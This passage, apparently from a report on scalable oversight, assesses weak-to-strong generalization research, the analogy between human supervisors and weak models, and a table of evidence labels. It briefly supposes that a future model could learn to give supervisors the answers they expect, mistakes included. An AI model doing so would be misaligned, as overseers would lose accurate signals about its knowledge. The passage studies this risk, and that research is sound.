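Improvement isn't certain in simple models either. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) calculates whether a student will do better or worse than its teacher for a given number of teacher-labeled examples. In some cases, the student does better in two separate ranges and worse between them. A developer who found an improvement at two dataset sizes therefore couldn't assume one at every size in between.

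### The analogy with human supervisors

Neither the measurements nor the theorem involves people supervising a superhuman system. Applying them to that case relies on the heuristic that people supervising superhuman AI are like a weak model supervising a strong one. The argument for this heuristic is that a strong model has already learned a great deal, so the supervisor only has to indicate which task to do.

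Burns and colleagues describe two main differences between their experiments and the supervision of future superhuman models that could make their results too optimistic. First, a future model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so it could learn to give the answers its supervisors expect, including their mistakes. The students in the experiments had no similar practice predicting small models. Second, the students had probably seen people do similar tasks in their original training data. A superhuman model may have knowledge that no human text contains, which could be harder to draw out.

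An image-recognition experiment began to address the second difference. An older network, AlexNet, supervised models that had learned from images without any labels. These models did much better than AlexNet, so weak supervision can draw out at least some knowledge that a model never saw demonstrated. But people can recognise the objects in those pictures, so the knowledge wasn't superhuman.

Another difference is that human supervisors may know only problems that are easier or more familiar than those the strong model faces. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) imitates this by training supervisors on data quite unlike the student's. In its method, the student learns how much weight to give each of several supervisors. The student usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor, without information about which one that was. A developer with several groups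 of human experts might use a similar method, though the supervisors in these tests were still models.

Burns and colleagues suggest testing the analogy by having children of about eight or nine supervise today's strongest models, to see whether the results resemble those with small models as supervisors. They also want to know whether a reward model trained this way stays accurate when a developer optimises another model against it. The over-optimisation experiments described earlier give good reason to doubt it would.

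Even if both tests gave good results, nobody could calculate a PGR for tasks that only a superhuman system can do, because that requires correct answers that nobody will have. Developers would have to rely on the analogy for those tasks without being able to check it.

### The completed status labels

The uses in the table follow the evidence requirements proposed earlier.

| | Measurement | Theorem | Analogy |
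|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Students usually outperform the weaker models that supervise them | Strong error is at most weak error minus disagreement | Weak models supervise strong ones much as people would supervise superhuman AI |
| Kind | Measured result with no fitted formula | Theorem | Heuristic |
| Assumptions | The correct answers used for scoring are reliable | Squared error; a convex set that contains the truth; training finds the best fit | People's errors resemble those of weak models; superhuman knowledge is as easy to draw out as the knowledge tested so far |
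| Tested range | Language tasks, chess and reward models in the GPT-4 family; small open models; one trial at production scale, with no clear gain | Close match on synthetic data; the simple limit was too low on three molecular datasets | No tests with superhuman systems; one image experiment on knowledge learned without labels |
| Main doubt | Weak results for reward models and at production scale | Whether the truth is in the student's set | Whether a superhuman model would simply imitate its supervisors |
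| Suitable uses | Choosing research questions; funding larger tests | Explaining one way a student can improve; suggesting which supervisors to try | Designing experiments; never the main reason for a release |
| Last check | November 2026; newest experiment from April 2026 | November 2026 | November 2026 |

Suppose a team now runs the test with children. It finds a small model that makes as many mistakes as the children do, and trains one copy of a strong model on each set of labels. If the PGR is 50% with the small model's labels and 20% with the children's, and repeating the test gives a similar difference, then the kind of mistake matters as well as the number. The analogy's label would then include the finding that experiments with model supervisors overestimated what human supervisors could achieve in this test. The main doubt about the analogy would become more serious if the strong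 model had mostly copied the children's mistakes.

If both PGRs were 50%, the analogy's tested range would also include children supervising models on questions that adults can check, but the doubt about superhuman knowledge would remain. In either case, we would add a new kind of supervisor to the measurement's label, and the theorem's claim and assumptions would stay the same.
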